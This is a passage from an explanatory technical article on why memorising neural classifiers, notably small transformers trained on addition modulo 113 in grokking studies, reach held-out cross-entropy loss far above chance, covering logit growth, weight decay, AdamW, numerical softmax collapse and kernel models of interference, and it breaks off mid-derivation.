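# Why memorising classifiers do worse than chance on held-out data, and what a uniform output costs

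## Chance-level loss and the networks that exceed it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. It might assign a photograph to a kind of animal, or the opening of a sentence to the word that follows it. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which output a probability for every class. Engineers train such a network on examples with known answers, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that the correct answers receive more probability. They then test it on examples kept out of training, called held-out data or test data, to see whether it has learned a rule that works on new inputs. A memorising network fits its training examples without learning such a rule.

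A memorising network often has a much higher loss, the usual measure of error, on held-out data than a guesser who gives every class the same probability. Its loss can be several times as high, even though it picks the right class just as often. In 2023 Neel Nanda, a researcher who reverse-engineers the computations inside trained networks, gave a short explanation: a network would have to learn to guess uniformly on unfamiliar inputs, and training on perfectly memorised examples never teaches it to do so.

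### Addition modulo 113

Nanda was talking about a toy problem, addition modulo 113. To add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 this way, you take their ordinary sum and subtract 113 if it is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and 113 possible answers, so the task is a classification problem with 113 classes and few enough inputs to list in full. Each answer is correct for exactly 113 of the pairs.

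Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this task. It had one layer, with four attention heads (the components that carry information from one input position to another) and 512 hidden units. Its input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the researchers read its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the pairs (3,830) and tested it on the remaining 8,939. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser, for 40,000 epochs, with each epoch a single step on the whole training set. They set weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero, to 1, which is high.

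The network has roughly 226,000 weights in its matrices, or about sixty for every training pair, so it has ample room to store the answers one by one. Its training loss would not show whether it had done so, because two predictors can have the same training loss and behave very differently on test data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out for this task.

Whether a network goes through a memorising stage depends on how much of the table it trains on. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses addition modulo 97 and trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs, on the ground that larger fractions let networks generalise without the delay. Nanda and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss disappears with enough data. There is no universal threshold, though. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a transformer trained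 on 60% of the pairs modulo 113 still had a long period of near-perfect training accuracy and low test accuracy. Weight decay, the penalty on weights, also matters. Google's PAIR research group trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task with ones and zeros and found that a model never gets past overfitting with too little weight decay and learns nothing with too much.

### From logits to loss

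The network's last layer outputs 113 raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In Nanda's example, adding 50 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio between two probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their logits, so a gap of 5 gives a ratio of about 150 and a gap of 10 gives about 22,000.

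Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged over examples and measured in nats. A network that puts 99% on the correct class has a loss of 0.01 nats on that example, and one that puts 1% there has a loss of 4.6. The uniform guesser gives each of the 113 classes a probability of 1/113, so its loss is ln 113 = 4.73 nats whichever class is correct. With K classes, the loss from guessing uniformly, with no information about the answer, is ln K. This is the chance-level loss. A network can have a higher loss than this, because the loss grows without limit as the probability on the correct class approaches zero.

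An untrained network's loss starts close to chance level. Its weights are small random numbers, so its logits are small and nearly equal, and softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities. This happens on training and held-out pairs alike.

### The two curves

Training loss and held-out loss start at the same level but diverge immediately. In the experiment of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy quickly reached 100% and training loss collapsed. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published rerun with the same settings, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, but accuracy on held-out pairs did not pass 90% until epoch 10,017. Researchers call this late jump grokking. A correct rule forms inside the network well before the jump, but for thousands of epochs the network answers unseen pairs as if it had only memorised. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different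 random starting points, and all five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400.

Held-out loss starts near 4.73 nats, rises as the network memorises, and falls only at the late jump. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Nanda described the memorising networks as "significantly worse than random".

How far the held-out loss rises above chance is hard to determine, because Nanda and colleagues show the rise as a curve and print no value for its peak. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, replotted the losses of a full run and described the held-out loss during memorisation as "essentially unchanged (or even slightly worse)", which seems to contradict Nanda. The logarithmic scale of Balcells's plot probably explains the difference. It has to reach below one millionth, so a doubling from 4.7 to 9.4 nats moves the line by less than a twentieth of the plot's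 height.

The model card of another reproduction, *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, is harder to reconcile. It gives the held-out loss in this phase as about 4.73 and describes this as random guessing over 113 classes. The figure matches ln 113 to two decimal places, so it looks more like the theoretical baseline than a measurement. With accuracy at chance, a network could only have this loss if its output were almost uniform on the 8,939 unseen pairs but put almost all the probability on one answer for each of the 3,830 training pairs. An exact peak has to come from the data, and 575-lab published a file of the loss at every epoch alongside its run.

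### What a departure from flat costs

The direction of the effect does not depend on any particular run, because it follows from the definition of the loss. Suppose that all K classes are equally common and that the network's output carries no information about which one is correct. Then, whatever probabilities $q_c$ the network outputs on some input, the correct class is equally likely to be any of the K. The expected loss is the plain average of $-\ln q_c$ over the classes, and a line of algebra splits it in two:

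$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln q_c = \ln K + \sum_c \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{1/K}{q_c} = \ln K + \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution u to the output q, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A network without information therefore has an expected loss of at least ln K, and it reaches that minimum only by giving every class the same probability.

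The loss uses the divergence from u to q, which weights every class equally. Each class with a probability near zero therefore adds a very large term, and a confident output has 112 such classes. If the loss used the divergence from q to u instead, a memorising network could at most double the chance-level loss, because that divergence cannot exceed ln K.

In terms of logits, the same quantity is $\ln \sum_c e^{z_c} - \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average logit. When the logits are close together, this exceeds ln K by about half their variance. A standard deviation of 1 adds about half a nat, while a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 nats, which is why an untrained network with small random logits has a loss so near the chance level.

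In a simple case of a larger preference, the network puts most of its probability on one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 112. That class is correct one time in 113, as expected by chance.

| Probability on the favoured class | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss at chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88% (uniform) | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.41 | 5.4 |
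| 90% | 0.11 | 7.02 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.32 | 9.2 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 13.93 | 13.8 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 18.53 | 18.4 |

In the 99% row, the network is right on one of 113 inputs, where its loss is 4.72 nats lower than the uniform guesser's. On each of the other 112, its loss is 4.60 nats higher, so its average loss is 9.2 nats, about twice the chance level. Higher confidence can barely increase the gain on the correct input, because a loss cannot fall below zero, but the loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit. Each further tenfold reduction in the probability left for the other classes adds about 2.3 nats to the average, which reaches 18.4 nats at 99.9999%.

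That last row is close to the confidence these networks reach on their training pairs. Balcells found training loss below one millionth after just over 1,000 epochs, and a loss of one millionth corresponds to a probability of 99.9999% on the correct answer. A network that was equally confident on unseen pairs, but right only by chance, would have a held-out loss near 18 nats. A real memorising network may not be equally confident on all pairs, so this figure illustrates the scale of the loss and does not estimate its actual peak.

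Accuracy is about 0.9% in every row of the table, and it depends only on which logit is largest. Multiplying all 113 logits by ten doesn't change which is largest, so accuracy stays the same, but it concentrates the probability on one class and sharply increases the loss. 575-lab describes its network as near chance on held-out pairs, while Nanda describes his as far worse than random. Both can be right, because the first description fits accuracy and the second fits loss. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* describes a similar experiment, apparently using squared error instead of cross-entropy, in which test loss rose for a while as test accuracy increased.

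How well does the assumption of no information fit? The classes are equally common over the full table and very nearly so in a random 70% of it, with about 79 held-out pairs for each answer. Information is the less certain half. Accuracy at chance suggests that the output carries little, but a network can lean slightly towards the correct class without ever ranking it first. An exact version of the identity allows for this. For a single example with correct class y,

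$$\text{loss} = \Big(\ln \sum_c e^{z_c} - \bar z\Big) - (z_y - \bar z).$$

The first bracket does not depend on the correct class. It equals ln K when the output is uniform and is larger when the network favours some classes over others. The second bracket is the correct class's score minus the average score across classes, and it averages to zero when the output carries no information about the correct class. Held-out loss therefore exceeds the chance level whenever, on average, the first bracket exceeds ln K by more than the value of the second.

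Nanda and colleagues ran an experiment in which the assumption holds almost exactly. They took the finished network, which had a test loss of about 0.00000024 nats after it had grokked, and set the output of its attention heads to zero. The heads are the only route by which the two numbers reach the position of the equals sign, where the answer appears. Without them the network outputs the same 113 probabilities for every pair, which carry no information about the sum, and the loss rose to 24.3 nats. By the identity, 4.73 of those are the chance level and the other 19.6 arise because the output is far from uniform. When they instead removed the ten directions in the hidden layer on which the network's method of addition relies, the loss rose to 5.27, and when they deleted the corresponding components from the logits of four other trained networks, it rose to between 6.5 and 11. These networks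 had all already learned to add, so the results don't measure the memorisation peak, but they show how easily a network with large logits exceeds the chance level once its outputs stop tracking the answer.

### Nanda's explanation

The identity gives the loss that confidence adds, but it does not explain why a network with no information about an input would answer confidently.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Nanda whether "memorise" meant that the networks were not at all accurate on data they had not seen. Nanda replied that they are worse than random, but he was talking about loss, not accuracy. He said this should not be surprising, because a network can only get random-level loss by outputting a uniform distribution on unseen inputs, which he called "a non-trivial task". The network would need some computation equivalent to "I have not seen this before, so be uniform". Training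 does not lead it to develop one. The network is always right on the training pairs, so a uniform output would never have lowered the training loss. It would have helped on the unseen pairs, but those are not used to update the weights.

He then restricted the claim, saying that the problem does not arise with "non-stupid tasks", because on those a model is confused about enough things for a uniform output to be the sensible default. An example illustrates the mechanism he likely had in mind. Suppose that an opening phrase occurs many times in a training text and that ten different words follow it equally often. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten has a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 nats on this phrase. If it puts 99% on one of them and shares the remainder equally among the other nine, its average loss is 6.1 nats. Overconfidence therefore raises the training loss, and each update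 pushes the model back towards a spread-out answer. Modular addition has no such cases, because each pair has one correct sum, the same in every epoch, and the ideal output on every training example is complete certainty.

"Uniform" is an imprecise description of what a model learns from ordinary data. A language model that is unsure of the next word does best by matching the frequencies of the plausible words, which are far from equal. Nanda also assumes that a model that learns to hedge on ambiguous training examples will hedge on inputs unlike any in training. He was speaking off the cuff and called the whole passage a tangent.

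The argument as he first put it has a gap. An untrained network already gives flat outputs on all 12,769 pairs without having learned anything. It is harder for a network to become confident on 3,830 pairs while staying flat on the other 8,939. Even if training never rewards a flat output on the unseen pairs, that explains only why nothing restores flatness once it is lost, not what pushed those outputs away from their starting point.

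Later in the interview, Nanda suggested a cause. The part of the network that memorises does "way worse than random", he said, "because it adds a ton of noise" to the outputs on test data. On this account, storing the answers to the training pairs also shifts the logits of pairs outside the training set, in directions unrelated to their correct sums. By the variance rule above, these shifts barely raise the loss while they are small, but they raise it substantially when the logits grow. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), which studies the same arithmetic modulo 113, overfitting under cross-entropy loss pushes a network towards "uncontrolled logit growth".

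## Why training makes a memorising network ever more confident

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its training accuracy cannot improve, but larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss. Each update changes the weights to lower that loss, so the logits keep growing.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

For an example with correct class y, the loss equals

$$\text{loss} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big),$$

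which depends only on the gaps between the correct logit and the others. When the network classifies the example correctly, all of these gaps are positive. Multiplying every logit by a constant c above 1 widens each gap, which shrinks each exponential and lowers the loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, prove this for a whole training set: if a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its logits always lowers its training loss. A network can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer. The loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

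Suppose a network outputs 113 logits, 5 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others. Its top choice is already correct, and it gives that class a probability of 57%, for a loss of 0.56 nats. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.005 nats, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0000002.

The effect of scaling on any example, right or wrong, follows from the derivative

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dc} = \sum_j q_j z_j - z_y,$$

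where the $q_j$ are the probabilities at the current scale. The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by those probabilities. If $z_y$ is the largest logit, it exceeds this average and the derivative is negative at every scale. If the network favours a wrong class, the average moves towards that class's logit as c grows and ends up above $z_y$. From then on the loss rises, roughly in proportion to c.

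A few unavoidable training mistakes are therefore enough to stop the growth. Suppose 1% of the training labels in a two-class problem contradict the network's answer whatever it learns, and the network favours its answer by the same logit gap on every example. The training loss is lowest at a gap of ln 99 = 4.6, which gives the network's answers a probability of 99%. A wider gap would raise the loss on the contradicted 1% by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. This is a simple example of Nanda's point about tasks where a model never fully fits some of its training data. Modular addition has no contradicted examples, so no finite gap minimises its training loss.

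If the logits for held-out pairs carry no information about the correct class, $z_y$ is on average equal to the plain mean of the logits. The softmax-weighted average is above that mean unless all the logits are equal, because softmax gives larger logits more weight. Each increase in scale that lowers the training loss therefore raises the held-out loss.

### How fast the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this growth for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. They assumed that the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, and that training uses plain gradient descent with a small fixed step size and no weight decay. After t steps, the weight vector is

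$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector in the max-margin direction, which keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The norm (length) of the weight vector therefore grows like ln t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. The norm also grows like ln t when there are more than two classes.

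A model with a single weight w and a loss of $e^{-w}$ shows where the logarithm comes from. The gradient also has size $e^{-w}$, so each step is smaller than the one before. Solving $dw/dt = e^{-w}$ gives a weight close to ln t and a loss close to 1/t after t steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the weight but divides the loss by a thousand.

Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples used to monitor training, can rise throughout training. The classifier's answers settle as the direction of the weight vector does, and its accuracy stops changing or improves slightly, but its scores keep growing in magnitude. A misclassified example has a score of about −a ln t for some positive a, and a loss close to a ln t. Soudry and colleagues prove that even one such example in the validation set makes the validation loss grow at least as fast as ln t.

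They then trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, again without weight decay.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
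| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by more than a quarter. The theorem does not cover a network like this one, but the norm of the last layer's weights grew roughly logarithmically, as the theorem predicts. It rose by 6.7 between epochs 50 and 400, and by 7.2 between epochs 400 and 4,000. Training loss fell by a factor of about 67 over the second period, which is faster than 1/t. This may be because the earlier layers were growing too, which would make the logits grow faster than the last layer's weights.

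Even at epoch 4,000, the validation loss was well below the chance level of 2.30 nats for ten classes, because the network classified 91% of the images correctly. If the other 9% account for nearly all of the loss, their average loss was about 13 nats, compared with at most 4 at epoch 50. A memorising network on modular addition is wrong on about 99% of held-out pairs, so it has almost no correct answers to bring its average loss down.

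Practitioners had already seen test loss rise while test error fell. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, both test loss and test error dropped at once. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They rescaled the loss to plot it with the error, so the size of the rise is unclear. Their explanation was that once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident.

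Soudry and colleagues wrote that the rise in validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advised monitoring validation error instead to decide when to stop training. Guo and colleagues regarded the rise as damage to the network's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The rise matters only to someone who relies on those probabilities rather than only the top answer.

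Guo and colleagues also found that more weight decay improved calibration, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy, though they did not claim to have shown causes. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) suggests that weight decay helps because it restrains the network's weights, which cross-entropy inherently tends to magnify.

### The direction of growth

In networks with several layers, training can mostly scale up the existing weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* describes experiments on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay, using a one-layer transformer and a simpler network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the updates quickly lined up with the weights, so each step mostly made them larger. The cosine similarity between updates and weights, which is 1 when their directions coincide, reached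 0.9 in the output layers.

Increasing all the weights by the same factor is an efficient way to enlarge the logits. In a network with three layers of weights, ReLU units and no bias terms, increasing every weight by 1% multiplies every logit by 1.01³, or about 1.03. The researchers call this scaling naive loss minimisation, because it lowers the training loss without changing any predicted class.

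To test whether it delays learning, they built an optimiser called ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad") that removes it. If θ is the vector of all the weights and g is the gradient, ⊥Grad updates the weights with

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta,$$

which is the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights. A small step in this direction turns the weight vector while barely changing its length. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without first overfitting.

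In a comparison of training methods, ordinary gradient descent lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. With weight decay, the losses moved the same way at first, but the test loss later fell. ⊥Grad lowered both from the start. These results are consistent with logit growth causing the early rise in held-out loss, but they do not isolate the cause, because the network trained with ⊥Grad also learned the rule for subtraction almost immediately, which would lower its test loss anyway. A cleaner test would limit the logit scale of a network that keeps memorising.

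Whether the logits grow without limit depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit rises, whereas squared error gives every output a target value and increases when a logit overshoots it.

### Weight decay and the balance point

Weight decay stops the growth. Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

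where α sets the strength of the penalty on the weights. Larger weights lower the cross-entropy term, but by less and less, because the gain shrinks exponentially as the gaps widen. The penalty keeps rising. At some finite size, the two effects cancel. Such a minimum has to exist, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero while the penalty grows without limit. Their theorem about scaling covers only the upward push, and they argue for the balance separately.

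Limiting a network's weights does not fully limit its confidence. In one run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200. By then its weight norm was at its highest and its test loss had already risen. Over the next 1,300 steps, the norm fell but the logits for the correct training answers kept rising.

The network's confidence at the balance point depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, which slows the growth to ln t. AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Its steps therefore stay about the same size as the gradient shrinks, until the gradient falls below ε, a small constant (usually 0.00000001) that AdamW adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

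Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where this leads. They measured confidence by the log-odds of the correct class,

$$m = z_y - \ln\sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} = \ln\frac{q_y}{1 - q_y}.$$

The gradient is proportional to $e^{-m}$ when the log-odds m are large, so it reaches the size of ε when m is near ln(1/ε). At that point the steps become small enough for weight decay to cancel them. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the formula predicts log-odds of 18.4, or a training loss of about 10⁻⁸ nats. The measured log-odds were 17.9 on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. When ε was reduced to 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the predicted values were 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured values were 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the log-odds rose past the predicted level and kept rising.

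This result explains how a network can be almost completely certain despite high weight decay. According to Barron and colleagues, weight decay of strength λ under AdamW acts like an ordinary penalty of strength ελ near the balance point, so a weight decay of 1 is equivalent to an α of only 0.00000001. The measurements come from the end of training, when the networks had learned to add, so they show how much confidence the optimiser permits, not how confident a network is while it only memorises.

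### When the arithmetic fails

Computers store numbers with too little precision to represent very confident outputs exactly. To avoid overflow when calculating softmax, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them. The correct class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the other classes together contribute $e^{-m}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives 1, and $e^{-m}$ falls below that threshold once $m$ passes about 16.6. The computed loss and the gradient on the correct class's logit are then exactly zero.

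*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* calls this softmax collapse and identifies it as the reason networks without weight decay often never generalise. In networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. With more training pairs, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse set in. The collapse came later in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand stopped learning in much the same way.

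They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function called StableMax, which grows only linearly for positive logits. Networks with StableMax generalised without weight decay, even though their weight norms grew substantially. StableMax avoids the rounding failure but does not stop the growth. When Barron and colleagues tested it, the final margins were in the thousands and test accuracy was about 97%. They obtained 99% to 100% by keeping softmax and rewriting the calculation so that it never adds the small number to 1.

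A collapsed network keeps changing. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, point out that rounding removes the correct class's gradient but leaves those on the wrong classes. The gradients over all the classes normally sum to zero. Without the correct class's gradient they no longer do, and the imbalance pushes the average of the last layer's weights in a constant direction. The average input to that layer drifts the opposite way, and each drift speeds up the other. Both then grow exponentially, much faster than the ln t growth that Soudry and colleagues describe.

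Eventually some examples drop back below the rounding threshold and their gradients reappear. By then the optimiser's running averages have become tiny, so the next update is about 50 times larger than the last and returns the loss to the level of random guessing. Calculating the loss in 64-bit precision removed these spikes. Rounding therefore explains part of the extreme growth in networks without weight decay, but not the underlying growth, which Barron and colleagues still saw with accurate gradients.

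The evidence on whether the collapse prevents generalisation is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. On another arithmetic task, Barron and colleagues recorded a spike that cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports that networks held at a fixed, very large weight norm generalised after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, where the collapse rate was 31%, but had not generalised by 60,000 steps in 64-bit arithmetic.

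However, rounding cannot explain the rise in held-out loss that Nanda described. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's team calculated the loss in 64-bit precision, where the threshold is 36.7, far above the 18.4 at which weight decay halts the growth.

The collapse also occurs outside arithmetic problems. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. These tokens were highly predictable, such as those in "example.org". Computing the loss at higher precision did not keep the logits small. After 100,000 steps, their mean was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit one. A higher mean does not imply more confidence, though, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

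### From logit scale to held-out loss

How much held-out loss results depends on how widely the logits spread on unseen inputs. A simple model treats the K logits on an unseen input as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, unrelated to the correct class. The correct logit then averages out, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}\Big].$$

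When s is small, many terms contribute to the sum and the earlier variance rule applies, so the loss is close to ln K + s²/2. When s is large, the largest logit dominates the sum and the loss is close to that logit. The largest of 113 normal draws is on average about 2.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the loss grows roughly as 2.55s.

The same calculation appears in physics in the random energy model, a simplified description of disordered materials in which every state has an independent random energy. As the number of states grows, the change between the two regimes becomes sharp and falls at $s = \sqrt{2\ln K}$, where both formulas give a loss of $2\ln K$, twice the chance level. For 113 classes, the change is gradual and centres on a standard deviation of about 3.

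| Standard deviation of the logits (K = 113) | Expected held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.73 |
| 1 | 5.22 |
| 5 | about 13 |
| 10 | about 26 |

The values for standard deviations of 5 and 10 come from approximations for the largest draws, not from a simulation. The small-s formula doesn't hold at a standard deviation of 10, where it would give 54.7 nats and overstate the loss by a factor of two. In the linear regime, doubling every logit doubles the loss, so if the logits grow like ln t, the held-out loss does too. This agrees with the result of Soudry and colleagues for linear classifiers.

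Real errors may look less like noise and more like a definite wrong answer. In a simulation by Varma and colleagues, the memorising part of the network adds a logit of w to one wrong class on each test input and nothing to the others. With 113 classes, the test loss from memorisation alone is then

$$\ln(112 + e^{w}),$$

which starts at ln 113 when w is zero and is almost equal to w once w is large. Log-odds of 18.4 on the training pairs correspond to a w of about 23. If a network were equally sure of its wrong answers on unseen pairs, its held-out loss would also be about 23 nats. In the normal model, a standard deviation of about 9 gives the same loss. Nanda and colleagues' trained network had a similar loss, 24.3 nats, without its attention heads, but a network that has only memorised may have smaller logits on unseen pairs.

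Scaling up the logits magnifies the differences between them but cannot create any. It therefore raises held-out loss only because learning the training pairs also makes the logits on unseen pairs unequal.

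## Why memorised answers affect unseen inputs

A network uses the same weights for every pair of numbers. A training step that stores the answer to one pair therefore also changes the logits of every other pair that depends on those weights. For a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the change on an unseen input x is approximately

$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta \sum_i S(x, x_i)\,\big(e_{y_i} - q(x_i)\big).$$

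The sum runs over the training examples. The vector $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 for the correct class of example i and 0 for the others, and $q(x_i)$ holds the network's current probabilities on that example. S measures how much the logits of two inputs depend on the same weights. To calculate it, multiply the slope of the output on x with respect to each weight by the slope on $x_i$, then add up the products. (In full, S has an entry for each pair of classes, but a single number is enough here.)

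The bracket is positive for the stored answer and negative for all the others. If S is positive, storing 7 as the answer to 100 + 20 raises the logit of 7 on the unseen pair and lowers the other 112 logits. The output on the unseen pair stays uniform only if S is zero for every training example or the contributions cancel in every class.

### A weighted sum of stored answers

If S stays the same throughout training, these changes simply add up. Starting from flat logits, the output on any input is then

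$$z(x) = \sum_i S(x, x_i)\,\lambda_i,$$

where the vector $\lambda_i$ collects everything that training has added on account of example i. A model of this form is called a kernel predictor, and S is its kernel. Its output on an unseen input is a sum of the stored answers, weighted by how similar each training input is to the new one.

Real networks change their kernel as they learn, but on modular addition they seem to do so late. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, measured the kernel of two-layer networks during training. It barely changed until the networks had fitted their training data, then changed drastically. Simple transformers behaved similarly. With much smaller initial weights, the gap between training and test accuracy disappeared, because the network's weights had to grow considerably before it could fit anything, and this growth changed the kernel before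 the network could memorise. A kernel predictor is therefore a reasonable model of the memorising phase, but not of later training.

In a small example that can be worked out by hand, each pair (a, b) becomes 226 numbers, with a 1 marking a among the first 113, a 1 marking b among the last 113, and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of two pairs counts the positions, first or second, where they have the same number. Squaring it gives a kernel of 4 for a pair with itself, 1 for two pairs that share only their first or only their second number, and 0 for the rest. Each of the 3,830 training pairs adds 5 times its kernel with the input to the logit of its own answer.

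On a training pair, the correct answer gets a logit of 20 from the pair itself. A wrong answer can occur at most once among the pairs with the same first number and once among those with the same second number, so its logit is at most 10. The predictor therefore gets every training pair right, with an average loss of about 0.0005 nats.

A held-out pair has no exact match in the training set, so no answer receives the 20 that an exact match would add to its logit. About 34 training pairs share its first number and another 34 share its second, and each adds 5 to the logit of its own answer. About ten wrong answers occur in both groups and reach 10, another 47 reach 5, and the remaining classes stay at 0. The average loss on held-out pairs is about 12.3 nats, compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess. The predictor stores only correct answers, and the excess loss comes entirely from partial matches.

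### Interference in a linear memory

Unseen inputs are affected even when no two inputs have anything in common by design. A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores a list of inputs and their answers,

$$M = c\sum_i e_{y_i} x_i^{\top}, \qquad Mx = c\sum_i e_{y_i}\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Suppose the inputs are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. A stored input has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the memory returns its answer with strength c. An unseen input has a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with each stored input, with a random sign. In 512 dimensions this is about 0.044, so a single stored example has little effect on the output for an unseen input.

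There are 3,830 of them, however, or about 34 for each of the 113 answers. Random contributions add up like a random walk, so the logit of each answer on an unseen input has a standard deviation of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{Kd}} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{3830}{113 \times 512}} \approx 0.26\,c,$$

where N is the number of stored examples and K the number of classes. A stored logit of 23 corresponds to the log-odds of 18.4 at which weight decay stops the growth of confidence under AdamW. With c = 23, the logits on unseen inputs have a standard deviation of about 5.9. The normal model from the previous section then gives a held-out loss of between 15 and 16 nats.

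The figure of 512 is the number of hidden units in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on about seven and a half pairs for each unit. The network cannot reserve a unit for every pair, so the units that help to produce one stored answer also respond to other inputs. Consistent with this, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks memorised more when all 12,769 pairs had random labels, which a network could only memorise.

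The estimate is very sensitive to d, though. In the kernel approximation, each weight is one dimension, and the transformer has about 226,000 weights. If the pairs pointed in independent random directions in that space, the standard deviation would be only 0.28 and the excess loss about 0.04 nats, so held-out loss would not be much worse than chance. But the network represents a number with the same weights in every pair that contains it, so pairs with a number in common overlap far more than random vectors do. The hand-worked kernel shows that these overlaps alone can increase the loss substantially.

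Training also removes interference only on the training pairs. If one stored answer disturbs the output on another training pair, the training loss rises and later updates correct the output. The same disturbance on a held-out pair doesn't affect the training loss, so it remains.

### Stored examples as the corners of a polygon

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed this kind of shared storage in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They trained a small network to compress an input of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two hidden values and then reconstruct it. With few training examples, the examples' hidden vectors formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the weights for the 10,000 individual features looked disordered. The network had stored whole examples instead of learning the features that make them up.

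Suppose the examples are at right angles to one another in the original space and the weights are built only from them. Multiplying out the network's two weight matrices then gives

$$\text{reconstruction of } x = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i X_i\,(h_i \cdot h) + b\Big),$$

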